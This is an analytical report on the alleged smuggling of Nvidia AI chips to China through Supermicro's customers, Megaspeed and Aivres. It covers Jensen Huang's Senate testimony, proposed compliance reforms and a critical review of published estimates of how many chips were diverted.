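The papers also show that Supermicro, like Nvidia, was suspicious. On 26 January 2024, it wrote to English that it was worried the servers would end up in China. The supposed Thai customer had not appeared in the emails, while Zheng's company, which was based in Hong Kong, had. Around the same time, somebody sent BIS an anonymous tip with screenshots of emails between English and Zheng. CRN does not report whether the tip came before Supermicro's letter or whether BIS contacted either company, so the informant may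 deserve some of the credit.

This was also not a very demanding test, since the men left the user of $62 million worth of servers out of the conversation about buying them and copied in a Hong Kong fitness company. They were more careful in private messages, which officers found on Kelly's phone in February 2026. Zheng told the others not to mention China, and English wrote that he wanted a written assurance that nothing illegal was going on. English's lawyers will presumably quote that request to the jury, and prosecutors may reply that people rarely ask for such an assurance unless they have doubts.

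Nvidia's statement covers only chips "from us", so it does not show whether the men tried other sellers. English allegedly tried again within three months. Officers arrested the first of the three men in March 2026, more than two years after the tip.

The sales to the Southeast Asian company are a more serious objection to Nvidia's claim. That buyer allegedly began its scheme in about October 2023, the same month that English first raised his order. In the fiscal year when Supermicro refused English's $62 million order, it sold the other buyer $99.7 million of servers, and it later sold that buyer about $2.4 billion more. Either Nvidia vetted this buyer and the buyer passed, or Nvidia's process did not cover all the important orders. One refused order is good evidence that checks can stop people who give themselves away, but it is little help in estimating how many others get through.

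### When the seller's own people take part

The most obvious difference between the two buyers is that Company-1 allegedly had an insider at Supermicro, Chang, whom it could ask what would satisfy the compliance staff, while English had to guess. An insider knows which documents reviewers will want, when an audit is coming and who will carry it out, and so can help a buyer prepare answers that look much better than an honest customer's hurried ones.

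If the charges are true, stricter know-your-customer rules would have achieved as little here as in the Janford Realtor case, because a board member already knew far more about the customer than any questionnaire could have revealed. A longer form would mostly have produced more false answers.

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the orders, stopped shipments, asked about data-centre space and ordered a second audit when the first was inadequate, so detection does not seem to have been the main problem. They apparently lacked the power to enforce a hold against a founder who sat on the board. A rule that only an independent officer may release a held shipment, with written reasons to the directors, would address this directly and cost very little. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to its chief executive and its board, according to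 EconoTimes. Reporting to the board helps less when one of the people involved is on it, as Liaw was at Supermicro.

Chang could allegedly arrange for a friendly auditor because the auditor came from Supermicro's own staff. An outside firm chosen by the directors would be harder to influence, though it would still want to be hired again. Its staff would also need enough technical knowledge to recognize a working server, which not all accountants have.

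Another approach is to have the chip maker check large orders as well as the server maker, as Nvidia did with English's. A smuggler would then need to deceive or recruit people at both companies. The Keelung charges, which concern an Nvidia manager and Supermicro employees together, suggest that this is possible. But the more people a scheme needs, the greater the chance that one of them will report it. The scheme in Southeast Asia allegedly involved a founder, a regional manager, several brokers, the buyer's executives and about 100 people moving boxes. Anonymous tips helped to start or advance the investigations in New Jersey and Thailand.

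## Megaspeed, a cloud company as buyer

According to prosecutors, the Southeast Asian company that bought $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers lied about keeping them. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to judge. It has data centres and paying customers, and it rented chips to Chinese companies while US rules allowed it. US officials suspect that some of its chips also went to China, but nobody has proved it. Prosecutors have announced no charges, and Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

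### A new owner and a new certificate

Megaspeed started as the Singapore business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. *Who is Megaspeed?* (Thairath Online, 2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that 7Road sold the business in 2023, about five months after the first US chip controls, to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that she had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road.

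In November 2023, three weeks after BIS announced its restrictions on sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad, Huang's company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company. The shell company belonged to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean whom other accounts call James Tan. Four days after the sale, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Megaspeed then had no customers and no experience running a data centre. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets.

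The sale could have been genuine despite its timing. A Chinese company that expects to lose access to chips has a good reason to sell a business that depends on them, and a genuine sale to a Singaporean would have been a lawful way to comply. It would be a sham only if Tan never took actual control. Four days is very short for a serious review, so Nvidia had presumably started earlier, while Huang's company was still the owner. If so, Nvidia's staff probably knew about the sale and could have asked why it was happening.

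### Who paid for the chips

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia chips, about 800 times the cash it had held at the end of 2023. The New York Times could not determine where the money came from. Reuters found much of the answer a year later in Megaspeed's internal records, which cover 110 contracts the company approved in 2024 and 2025.

Two of the largest transactions were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Megaspeed's $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (The News International, 2026) describes one as a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and the other as a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the Alibaba unit's deposits at $3.6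 billion, about the sum of the two amounts, which suggests that both payments were deposits.

Each transaction works out to about $3.45 million per system. In late 2025 Megaspeed imported GB300s, which combine Nvidia's newest AI chips with a general-purpose processor, for about $45,000 per chip. At that price, a rack of 72 chips would have cost about $3.2 million. If the systems in the contracts were racks of that size, they would hold about 76,000 chips in total, and Alibaba's deposits would have covered the full price. Since Alibaba will also use the machines, deposits that large look a lot like a purchase.

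Under US law, Megaspeed could rent chips to a Chinese company, but buying them on a Chinese company's behalf could be illegal. Megaspeed might reply that a small cloud company building for one big customer needs money in advance, and that a refundable deposit entitles the customer to its money back, not to the machines. The contracts may settle whether Megaspeed was renting out its own chips or buying them for a customer, for example if they specify who keeps the hardware when the computing capacity agreements end in 2028. Megaspeed and Alibaba both deny violating US restrictions.

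Reuters put the total value of the recorded deals at $13.3 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), that total also includes deposits, loans and about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The same chips can therefore be counted more than once, and the total is not the amount Megaspeed spent on chips.

### The supply route through Aivres

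Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia products worth nearly $2 billion, about half of it in the first three months. One of the earliest shipments, on 27 June, contained $25.4 million of servers with H800s, chips that Nvidia could no longer sell in China. A New York Times reporter who went to the importer's registered address outside Kuala Lumpur found a dilapidated shopfront with a construction company's sign.

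Most of the equipment came from Aivres, a server maker in San Jose, California, owned by the Chinese company Inspur. In March 2023 the US government put Inspur on the Entity List, a list of organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Inspur then renamed its California business Aivres but kept the same offices and staff, according to Prokerala's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026). Aivres itself is not on the list and has Nvidia's highest partner status, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026).

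The route needed no false paperwork in the United States. Aivres could buy Nvidia's chips without a licence because a delivery in California is not an export, even though Nvidia could not have shipped the same chips to Inspur in China. Aivres then built the servers and sent them to Malaysia. That shipment didn't need a licence either if the buyer was really Singaporean. Megaspeed installed the servers and rented them to Chinese customers. Aivres' ownership was public, whereas Hao Global, the Houston company, had to conceal its Chinese buyer at every stage.

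From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology, including more than $3 billion of Blackwell servers. Prokerala reports that the Blackwell servers went on from Southeast Asia to China. Kommersant reports instead that the recipients were Megaspeed and another cloud company in Malaysia, Aolani, which rented computing power to Chinese companies. Kommersant's account fits the rest of the evidence better.

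Congress or BIS could close the gap by requiring a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States. But a broad rule might also cover Lenovo, which has one of its headquarters in Beijing and sells ordinary servers to American customers. A narrower rule could cover only subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List. That would have stopped Nvidia from supplying Aivres without a licence, and would have required no investigation.

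### Boxes in Malaysia

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Sedenak Tech Park, in the Malaysian state of Johor, because the company was buying so much Nvidia equipment. Some of it was still in boxes. This is suspicious because a company can show an inspector boxed servers and then ship them elsewhere, as Supermicro's customer allegedly did. US officials shared their concerns with Nvidia and the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities, but they had no conclusive evidence that any chips had gone to China. About half of Speedmatrix's $2 billion of equipment arrived after the visit.

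In June 2025, American officials and local police carried out a check at Megaspeed in Singapore, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed that month. By late July, trade records no longer showed advanced Nvidia chips arriving, although Morgan Stanley had expected Megaspeed to buy up to $3.2 billion of Nvidia's best computers over the following year.

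Supply then resumed. In November 2025 Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia says the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements since the ban, but that can hardly explain a delivery this large. McGuire suggests that Aivres may have been the supplier. Megaspeed's internal records give this some support, as they include an $804 million order for GB300s from a supplier linked to Inspur. The two amounts are close enough that they may refer to the same goods.

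Nvidia's ban on sales to Megaspeed seems to have applied only to Nvidia's own sales. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company. Another supplier checking on Megaspeed would have found Nvidia's public endorsement and might not have known about the private ban.

### The 50,000 missing chips

Bloomberg's reporters counted about 136,000 Nvidia chips, more than half of them Blackwell chips, in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records from Megaspeed's founding to November 2025. Nvidia gave US officials its own count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Bloomberg found that Nvidia's count was 50,000 lower than the total in the customs records, which implies that Nvidia had counted about 86,000.

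The gap of 50,000 chips is more than seven times the number that Hao Global tried to buy. At the average import value of about $34,000 a chip, it is worth $1.7 billion. But the gap is between two sales counts, so it doesn't show that 50,000 chips are missing from data centres. Epoch AI describes it as a gap between imports and the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, which would be much stronger evidence of diversion.

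There are several possible innocent explanations. Nvidia relies on its partners to report their sales, and if one of them left some out, the chips would be missing only from Nvidia's records. Customs records can also overstate the total, because a server that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in both countries' imports. Some chips may have been in warehouses waiting for a data centre to open. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found.

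Storage becomes a less convincing explanation the longer the chips sit unused. At the October 2025 rent for an H100, leaving 50,000 chips idle would cost about $2 million a day in lost rent, and Blackwell chips rent for more. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. A landlord may not know whose machines a tenant has installed, particularly if the tenant has sublet the space, so these statements are not decisive either. Nvidia declined to comment on them.

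One possible explanation is that Megaspeed or one of its customers sent the chips to China. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of this in 2025, but found that Megaspeed's imports were too large for its data centres. Comparing imports with data-centre capacity is useful because it relies less on what the company chooses to show a visitor. Even if each chip used only as much power as an H100, 136,000 of them would need about 95 megawatts before cooling. The data-centre operators and electricity companies would know whether Megaspeed had that much power.

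The suspicious explanation has become more plausible since Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Chinese financing records list a rack of GB300s as security for a $14 million loan (EconoTimes, *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*, 2026). The loan is more than four times what such a rack would have cost at Megaspeed's import prices, so the lender either had other security or valued the rack at Chinese black-market prices.

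Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the equipment, traced it to a customer in Malaysia and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai (The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer*). Reporters have not shown that Megaspeed ever owned the equipment, and a rack holds only 72 chips. But the equipment is physical evidence that restricted chips can go from Malaysia to China, even when the first shipment has an export licence.

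### Other Chinese-owned buyers in California

On 25 November 2026, CBS News published an investigation titled *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*. The two companies were Aivres and RiCloud AI of San Jose. RiCloud is an Nvidia "preferred partner", which gives it access to Nvidia's best chips and technical support. The nonprofit C4ADS, which did the analysis for CBS, found that RiCloud belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, a company in Shenzhen.

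*Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a $120 million agreement under which RiCloud leases Nvidia servers to a Taiwanese whisky company. The whisky company made $609,000 in profit last year, so the lease is worth almost 200 times its annual profit. Any supplier who heard about the lease should ask who will pay for it and who will use the servers. The company may have found investors or a large customer, and plenty of unlikely companies have gone into AI.

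CBS also reported that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a university run by China's military. The degree is weak evidence about where RiCloud's chips go, and the whisky lease deserves more attention. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government has not accused RiCloud or Aivres of wrongdoing. Both appear to have been allowed to buy the chips, which is a reason to change the rules rather than prosecute the companies.

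The investigation also covered Topmost, a company reportedly linked to a California businessman recently charged with chip smuggling. On its website, Topmost describes itself as an authorised reseller for 2CRSi, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips. In October 2CRSi disclosed that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client that "we ourselves had reported to the authorities". If the disclosure is accurate, a seller again noticed something wrong, but the disclosure doesn't show how much the client had already bought.

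In response to the wider scandal, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners in late November to stop shipping servers with its chips to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited by Deutscher. The halt would cut off honest cloud companies as well as dishonest ones, and it is unclear whether it is temporary.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers with Nvidia's chips had been smuggled into China, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He said the company had never knowingly diverted chips and had no proof that Megaspeed had done so, but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

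Huang also gave a new explanation for the ban. He said Nvidia's inspectors had often found servers still in boxes, which is normal for weeks or months after delivery. Eventually the inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, put the company on a no-sale list. This account is hard to reconcile with some of Nvidia's earlier statements.

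| Date of statement | Nvidia's account of Megaspeed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Repeated visits had found no evidence of diversion | The New York Times |
| Mid-November 2025 | Inventory checks had found everything in its place, and the US government had said Nvidia need not cut Megaspeed off | Stanciuc |
| About August 2026 | Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity (Teter, according to a person familiar with the call) | Stanciuc |
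| November 2026 | Nvidia had banned sales and shipments in June 2025 | Stanciuc |
| 3 December 2026 | Megaspeed had blocked some inspections before the ban | The Korea Times |

Some of these statements are compatible. Nvidia could have stopped selling as a precaution without having found any diversion, and later visits might have covered the boxes that Megaspeed had refused to open. But in October 2025 Nvidia told The New York Times that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, and Nvidia did not explain why. If Nvidia had banned sales to Megaspeed four months earlier, it is strange that it didn't mention the ban. The statements also differ on whether Nvidia stopped selling because of bad publicity or blocked inspections.

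Huang's remark about customers' customers fairly describes many sales, but not those to Megaspeed. Nvidia had certified the company and sent staff to inspect its data centres. Nvidia officials told The New York Times in 2025 that Megaspeed had raised no red flags. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told the newspaper that it raised many, including its ownership and its possible ties to sanctioned companies. US officials had also told Nvidia of their concerns after the 2024 inspection.

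Huang testified that he probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025. Nvidia employees had voiced suspicions about Tommy English's order in early 2024, so either the warning did not reach him or his recollection is wrong. The Korea Times reports that Teter's testimony the day before contradicted Huang's. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors, and committee chairman Tim Scott demands that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. McGuire thought the hearings revealed "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia but left unanswered the most important question, how many chips went to China.

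Huang also had a conflict of interest. He acknowledged that he had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, while her company was buying billions of dollars of Nvidia's chips. He had not told the board or the government about it, and he denied giving her sensitive information. Even if he never intervened, an employee reviewing Megaspeed might have hesitated to recommend banning a customer close to the chief executive. Nvidia's board has opened an independent investigation. The compliance officer Nvidia plans to appoint will report to both the board and Huang. In a case like this one, only the board could have acted on the officer's concerns without a conflict of interest.

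US authorities confirmed in November 2026 that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of possible export violations (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). The department can demand bank records and put witnesses under oath, so it may be able to establish where the chips went, which Nvidia and the reporters could not do.

### What a seller can learn about its customer

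Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that Megaspeed's owner was "headquartered outside China, with no China shareholders". On paper this was probably correct, since Tan is Singaporean and owns the shell company that owns Megaspeed. But the shell company's registered address was an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach him, and Tan lives in Shanghai, according to a letter published by Senator Cotton's office. A human resources manager at Megaspeed told The New York Times that most of the directors were based in China and seldom visited Singapore. C4ADS concluded that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, and public records establish little beyond that.

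A company register shows who legally owns a company but not whether the owner takes instructions from somebody else, so a Singaporean who lends his name to a Chinese company would look the same in it as one who had bought the business. Megaspeed was a real company registered in Singapore, so it was bound to pass most know-your-customer checks.

Asking who was paying would have worked better. A company with $5.7 million cannot buy billions of dollars of chips on its own, so Nvidia or Aivres could have asked for Megaspeed's financing agreements before the first large delivery. Those would probably have led to Alibaba. The sale might still have gone ahead, since Alibaba could lawfully be a tenant, but the seller's lawyers would have had a specific question to answer: whether Megaspeed was buying the machines for itself.

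A seller cannot establish from forms filled in before a sale what a customer will do with the chips. But it can deliver in stages, holding back each batch until the customer has installed the previous one and let inspectors check its serial numbers. Megaspeed bought $1 billion of equipment in its first three months of large orders, so even a crude version of this rule would have limited how much could have been diverted. The rule would also delay honest companies whose data centres are behind schedule, and it would have to apply to Aivres as well as Nvidia.

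Nvidia can fairly point out that the government had much of the same information. BIS saw the boxes in September 2024, and Nvidia says officials told it in 2025 that it did not have to cut Megaspeed off. The officials may have wanted to keep an investigation secret, or lacked the evidence for a formal ban. Other suppliers had no official warning about Megaspeed when 17,544 more chips arrived that November.

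## How many chips have been diverted

Nvidia, US officials and reporters still disagree about what happened to 50,000 chips at Megaspeed, a single company that inspectors visited several times. Nobody can count all the smuggled chips, so every estimate of the total is extrapolated from a few known cases.

There are three public estimates. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, arrives at 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI published a figure of 660,000 H100e for the same period in April 2026. Its 90 per cent interval, the range that it thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number, runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (Epoch AI dates ChinaTalk's estimate to April 2025, which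 must be a mistake, because Zakaria used the Supermicro indictment of March 2026.)

The number of chips can differ a lot from their total in H100 equivalents (H100e). The conversion uses each chip's highest rate of 8-bit operations, as Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* explains, so an A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e and a B200 as about 2.5. An H20 counts as 0.15, although ChinaTalk says it is arguably better than an H100 for running trained models.

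| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| ChinaTalk, using the CNAS figure for 2024 | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
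| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

According to Epoch AI's figures, smugglers moved about two-thirds more chips in 2025 than in 2024 but three times as much computing power, because they had switched to B200s. ChinaTalk mistakenly counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model were less powerful A100s, so the correct figure is closer to 103,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's total should be about 415,000. The error is small compared with the uncertainty interval, which spans more than a million.

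### Sellers multiplied by sales

The CNAS estimate depends mainly on how many sellers in China dealt in restricted chips and how many chips each sold. Grunewald and Fist assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, roughly half to double the 70 that the Wall Street Journal had found, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The middle of those ranges, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 sellers with about 1,560 chips a year each, or 118,000 chips in all. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range, to see how widely the total could vary.

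Grunewald and Fist also modelled a route through cloud companies, in which one to ten companies in South and Southeast Asia would each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40 to 99 per cent of them to China. They gave a 75 per cent chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024, 20 per cent that both routes did, and 5 per cent that the whole framework was wrong.

The number of chips sold per seller is the weakest input. Press reports suggested an average of about 200 a year, but Grunewald and Fist used this as the bottom of their range, not the middle, because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000 chips or more. At 200 chips each, 75 sellers would have sold only 15,000. The higher figure is defensible, since a few big dealers can account for most of a market, but it is based more on judgement than on data. In October 2023, they had estimated a 50% chance that smugglers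 would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

ChinaTalk used the CNAS result for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Its median for 2025 was initially 240,000 H100e, but the Supermicro indictment led it to raise that by 30 per cent, to 312,000.

Epoch AI used the CNAS model for part of its work. The three estimates are close partly because they share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

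### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch AI starts with a list of 12 alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The listed cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

It then discounts the list because some allegations may be false or exaggerated. It assumes that about 80 per cent of what the sources allege is accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 per cent. It also gives the two largest cases their own ranges. Supermicro's customer may have sent between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers to China, and Megaspeed may have sent between zero and 50,000 chips.

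It then divides the result by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light, which it estimates at about 25 per cent. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI makes a separate estimate based on sales in China. It multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, much as CNAS did, but allows for between 20 and 200 sellers in 2025 because reporters counted them less often that year. It also raises the upper limit on sales per seller for the months after the H20 ban, when the distributor Gate of the Era reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. In each run of the simulation, sales rise or fall across the whole market, and individual sellers vary around that level. If every seller varied independently, the highs and lows would mostly cancel out and the range would be too narrow. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per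 cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers and scales the total up to cover the rest. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

In a simplified version of the first calculation, the total depends heavily on the detection rate, meaning the share of all smuggling that the list captured. Taking 80 per cent of the 282,000 H100e on the list leaves about 226,000. The total would then be 282,000 if the detection rate were 80 per cent, and 2.26 million if it were only 10 per cent.

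| Assumed detection rate | Total if the two largest cases count in full (H100e) | Total if they count at the middle of their ranges (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |

Epoch AI's published range is narrower than 282,000 to 2.26 million, partly because it doesn't count Supermicro and Megaspeed in full, which lowers the upper end. The last column allows for this, and its range is close to the published 180,000 to 1.6 million for diversion.

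In each run, the simulation draws one figure from the diversion estimate and one from the resale estimate, then averages them, giving more weight to diversion. The average is extreme only when both draws are extreme in the same direction, which is rare. Averaging also raises the median, because an occasional very high draw pulls the average up further than a very low one pulls it down. The combined median is therefore 660,000, closer to the resale median of 700,000 than to the diversion median of 530,000, even though diversion has more weight.

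Averaging the two estimates probably makes the answer look more certain than it is. Averaging reduces error when the estimates have unrelated errors, but these two share five cases and much of their press coverage. Epoch AI could instead have had each run pick one of the two estimates. If each run had a 60 per cent chance of picking the diversion estimate, the median would be about 590,000 and the interval roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million.

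### A borrowed detection rate

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its estimate of 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments through company records.

That last argument is good, and the Houston and Supermicro cases support it. But Epoch AI needs the share of chips detected, which may be very different from the share of smugglers detected. If one of ten smugglers moves 90 per cent of the chips and is the only one caught, investigators have detected 10 per cent of the smugglers but 90 per cent of the chips. Large chip purchases attract attention, as Megaspeed's did from BIS in 2024, so the share of chips detected may well be above 25 per cent.

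Delays in disclosure can make the count too low. Prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges almost a year after the shipments that the charges describe in most detail. Other investigations from 2025 may still be secret, and a list made in April 2026 would miss them.

Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the rate. The main text has 10 to 80 per cent, while a note has 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, 24.5 is halfway between 10 and 60, so the simulation probably used the range in the note. Using 60 instead of 80 per cent in the simplified calculation would raise the bottom of the estimate from 282,000 to 376,000 but would not change the top.

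### Two cases make up most of the list

Supermicro's customer accounts for about 141,000 H100e on the list and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90 per cent of the list's total. Both figures involve guesses about the type of chip. For Supermicro, Epoch AI converted $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips and assumed that half were B200s. If all of them had been H100s, the figure would be about 80,000 H100e.

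Epoch AI divides by the detection rate, which magnifies any mistake in these entries. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, each chip wrongly listed adds more than three to the total, even after the discount for doubtful allegations.

At the low end, if only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specify had reached China and Megaspeed had diverted nothing, the list would total about 59,000 H100e and the estimate of all smuggling would fall to about 190,000. This is probably too low. Prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the buyer ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. They have not named the buyer, but *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that OBON, a Bangkok company, received about $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case. Those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity,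 and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

The Megaspeed entry is less certain. Epoch AI quotes a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Inspectors had therefore not seen the missing 50,000, which is better evidence of diversion than a mismatch between two sets of sales records. But Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one". Nvidia has not published how many it found there, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's diversion estimate should fall by nearly 30 per cent.

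Courts have settled very little of what is on the list. The 1,776 chips in Hao Global's plea deal are about 1 per cent of the listed chips. Willy Sun's guilty plea in October 2026 makes the Supermicro entry more credible but does not establish how many servers went to China. Two other entries, covering about 15,600 chips in total, add up to the $390 million in the Singapore fraud case. The chief executive of Aperia, the cloud company named in one of them, has pleaded not guilty. Several of the smaller entries rest on what smugglers, often using assumed names, told reporters.

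### Counting the same chip twice

Epoch AI's two estimates must count some of the same chips. The Financial Times found that Supermicro servers were popular with Chinese dealers in 2025, and some of them may be the same servers that prosecutors say were diverted through Supermicro's customer. This overlap doesn't inflate the total, because Epoch AI averages the estimates instead of adding them, but it means that each estimate provides less independent support for the other.

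Repeat sales inside China are a more serious problem. Multiplying the number of sellers by the sales each one makes counts transactions, so a server that passes from a distributor in Guangdong to one in Shanghai and then to a user may count twice. Brokers who claim to have sold a server when they only introduced the buyer would add to the error. Both the CNAS estimate and the resale half of Epoch AI's could therefore be too high, but it is impossible to tell by how much without data on how often dealers sell to one another.

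### Evidence since April 2026

The best later check uses trade statistics from Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another study for Epoch AI. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the $31,000 a chip implied by the Supermicro entry, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's median count. Thailand, Hong Kong and other routes could have carried the rest, but this comparison does not show that they did.

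Trade gaps can also have innocent causes. Malaysia might record a server as going to Singapore, while China records the same server as coming from Malaysia. And the method misses anything smugglers declare as something other than a server.

Grunewald recounts a newer claim from two people who know Alice Huang. They told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, which took about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be more chips than Epoch AI's entire list contains. It is unclear how many of them were also among Megaspeed's purchases, and a claim from two acquaintances needs more support before it can be added to a total.

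SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported in December that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If $2.5 billion of servers need 100 megawatts, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.2 million chips, a little above the top of Epoch AI's range. The two figures may not cover the same chips, because SemiAnalysis wrote almost a year after Epoch AI's cut-off and some now-restricted chips entered China lawfully before the rules changed.

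Customs records and seizures capture far less diversion than Epoch AI estimates. C4ADS identified 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in all, that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, and said its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that officers seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million in June 2026. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure, announced in October. Even if every server seized in June held eight chips, the total would be 576, or about one for every 800 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, which is too few to indicate how many chips were diverted overall.

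### China's share and the world's

Nvidia calls chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is fair on a world scale, since 660,000 H100e is only 3 per cent of the world total of about 20 million that ChinaTalk cites, but the same quantity is very large for China.

| Source of China's computing power | H100e | Share of total |
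|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |

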